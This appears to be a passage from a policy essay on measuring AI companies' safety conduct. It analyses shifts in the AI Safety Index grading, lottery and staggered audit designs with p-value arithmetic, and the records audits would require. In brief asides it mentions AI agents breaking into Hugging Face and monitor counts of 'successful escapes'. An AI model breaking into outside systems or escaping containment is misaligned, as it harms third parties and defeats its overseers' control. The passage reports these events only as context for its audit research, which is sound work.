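| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Governance indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
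|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 6 | 42 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Dec 2025 | 8 | 35 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The choice of companies alone can change the result. The average score for all graded companies rose from 1.25 in 2024 to 1.56 by December 2025, then fell to 1.27 in 2026, which suggests almost no improvement over the whole period. The average for the six companies in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.74, then fell to 1.63, which suggests a moderate improvement.

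The governance indicators changed even more. In 2024, they included internal review, the topic most closely related to whether executives use test results. By July 2025, the institute had dropped it, and three of the five remaining indicators concerned whistleblowing. In December 2025, the institute moved lobbying on safety laws to another area. Anthropic's governance grade then fell from A- to B-, although in the same edition the institute credited the company with better governance for sharing details of its whistleblower policy.

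The move probably explains part of that fall. Anthropic had supported some safety laws, and reviewers had praised xAI in 2024 for backing a Californian bill. Both companies did worse on governance when lobbying stopped counting towards it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which reviewers had criticised for lobbying against safety rules, all did better.

Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so a new panel can grade the same evidence differently. Only four reviewers served on all four panels. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the average of these four reviewers' grades in the areas they graded every time.

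A company's grade can also rise because reviewers have better information, even if its conduct hasn't changed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the survey in July 2025 but did in December. Z.ai and DeepSeek both gained at least half a point in the December edition, which was the first to give reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI regulation. The companies may have changed too, but the grades can't show how much of the gain was due to the explanation.

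A grade can fail to reflect the most important change, even when the grading method stays fairly stable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B-. A grade can also change because of a small difference in score, as when OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03.

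Each company that joined the index after the first edition came last in its first appearance: DeepSeek, then Alibaba Cloud, then Mistral. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit of face analysis had left out, also did badly in the later tests. These results could mean that public grading leads companies to improve, but the three newcomers to the index might have come last even if nobody had graded the others. The institute began with the most prominent developers, and none of the three answered its survey.

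Researchers would learn more by checking whether companies acted on specific requests than by comparing their grades. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies. A year later, only Anthropic had done so. California's SB 53, which has its own rules on reporting channels, had taken effect in the meantime, so Anthropic's decision to publish may not be due to the index.

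The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics from Stanford and other universities produce, has the same problem in the opposite direction. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 edition added indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so companies' openness may have fallen by much less than 18 points, or not at all.

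The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture and that it can't verify what companies tell it. The July 2026 edition covers evidence only up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so none of the four editions covers the reforms that followed.

### The problem of few companies

A lottery would give better evidence than grades, but there are few companies to draw from. Suppose that six developers agree to take part and a lottery picks three of them for a year of audits. At the end, researchers rank all six by the share of bad results they acted on. The number of ways to pick three companies from six is:

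$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3! \times 3!} = 20$$

If audits had no effect, the ranking would have been the same whichever companies the lottery picked, and the chance of it picking the top three would be 1 in 20. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to audits if they do nothing. Researchers conventionally want a p-value of 0.05 or less, so this study could only just meet the standard, and only if every audited company ranked above every unaudited one. If an unaudited company came third and an audited one fourth, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10.

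Twelve companies would make a large difference:

$$\binom{12}{6} = 924, \qquad p = \frac{1}{924} \approx 0.001$$

The value would still be only about 0.002 with one such swap in the middle of the ranking. But this would require almost every major frontier developer to join, including direct competitors in the US and China.

Researchers might want to pair similar companies and audit one from each pair at random, since companies such as Anthropic and Mistral differ in many ways besides audits. Pairing makes the comparison fairer but reduces the number of ways to assign the audits. Six pairs allow only 2⁶ = 64 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.016. Measuring each company every week would make its score more precise but wouldn't lower that minimum, because the number of companies would stay the same.

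### Designs that could work

Researchers could learn more from a small number of companies by staggering the audits. Every company would get the same audit, with one starting each quarter in an order decided by lottery. Researchers would check whether each company's conduct improved soon after its audit began, using the companies still waiting as a comparison. Six companies can start in 720 different orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0014, compared with 0.05 if the lottery only picks three of the six to audit. The design works less well if companies prepare for their audit months ahead, or if habits take years to change.

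Something like this has begun, though without a lottery. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their new arrangements with outside evaluators about a month apart. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's September essay, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. If their companies make similar arrangements, outsiders could compare the dates. But companies that volunteer early may already be more careful, and evaluators have different powers at different companies.

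Competitors also react to each other. For example, Anthropic searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. An audit at one company could therefore improve conduct at companies still waiting to be audited, and comparing the two groups would underestimate the effect of audits.

A single large company could run a much bigger trial by auditing teams chosen at random. If it has 20 teams that train or test models and audits 10 of them, it can choose those 10 in 184,756 ways. Preventing the audits from affecting the other teams is harder. A research lead who oversees both an audited team and an unaudited one will probably apply what she learns to both. The trial also can't show whether audits change what the chief executive does, because all the teams have the same one.

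The company could instead choose audit dates at random, for example one month in each quarter, and compare audited months with the others. This would show whether people behave better while auditors are watching. But it would be a poor test of culture, because a real change in habits would continue into the months without an audit, and the comparison could then show no difference even though the audits had worked. To detect a lasting change, the company would also need measurements from before the first audit, and preferably a comparison group of teams whose audits start later.

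Audit laws will soon provide more before-and-after comparisons, but these are less reliable without similar companies outside the law to compare against. Suppose that after a new law, large developers close the typical finding in 25 days instead of 40. If similar companies outside the law went from 40 days to 30 over the same period, the law would explain about 5 days of the 15-day improvement, since the other 10 would probably have happened anyway. A law that covers every large developer at once leaves no similar companies for this comparison. Smaller developers are a poor substitute because they have fewer staff, fewer findings and often less dangerous models.

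The timing of a law can still help researchers measure its effect. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents. A sudden fall in reporting times that month would be stronger evidence of the law's effect than a gradual one, especially if companies take as long as before on tasks the law doesn't cover. If companies prepare early, the change would be less sudden, and another major incident around the same date could make it impossible to tell what caused the change.

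Lawmakers could phase in audits by lottery, much as California chose factories for inspection, so that developers still waiting form a comparison group. Qualified auditors are scarce, so some companies will have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. Developers chosen first might still complain about unequal treatment. All developers would keep their existing safeguards and legal duties in the meantime.

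The most practical first step is probably a trial that audits randomly chosen teams at one company, because a single chief executive can approve it. The trial would show whether audits can change how testers and engineers work there. Starting audits at different times in different companies would take longer to arrange, but it could also show whether audits change senior leaders' decisions.

### What companies would have to release

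Companies publish very little of the data that these studies need. *AI Safety Index* grades rely mainly on public information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that such information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Researchers would need at least:

- a dated record of each evaluation, with the plan before the result, the result itself, the final decision and the person who made it
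- every serious finding, including open ones, with the dates and the name of whoever checked the fix
- all exceptions, and all decisions that a rule did not apply
- the number of near-miss reports and monitor alerts, and how much activity the monitors covered
- survey questions, response rates and results, including answers from people who have left
- pay, promotion and departure records for employees who raised concerns, and for comparable colleagues

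Much of this is too sensitive to publish. A record of unresolved findings could help an attacker, and in a small team even anonymous figures could identify the one person who objected. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarise material that auditors can't see directly, though Greenblatt's experience with AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation is a reason for caution. Outsiders could publish combined totals for several companies and leave out personnel records.

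Companies would also have to agree on definitions. If one company counts every blocked network request as a near miss and another counts only successful escapes, some readers will think the first is far more dangerous, and others will think it is far more honest. A regulator could set the definitions by prescribing a common reporting form.

Lawyers may advise against keeping such detailed records, because a list of exceptions would help anyone suing the company. This is a serious obstacle, especially for OpenAI, which California is already suing. A company could give the records to an independent researcher under an agreement that fixes the measures and the analysis before anyone sees the results. It would still have to start recording before the audits begin, because nobody can reliably reconstruct later what an executive planned before she saw a test result.
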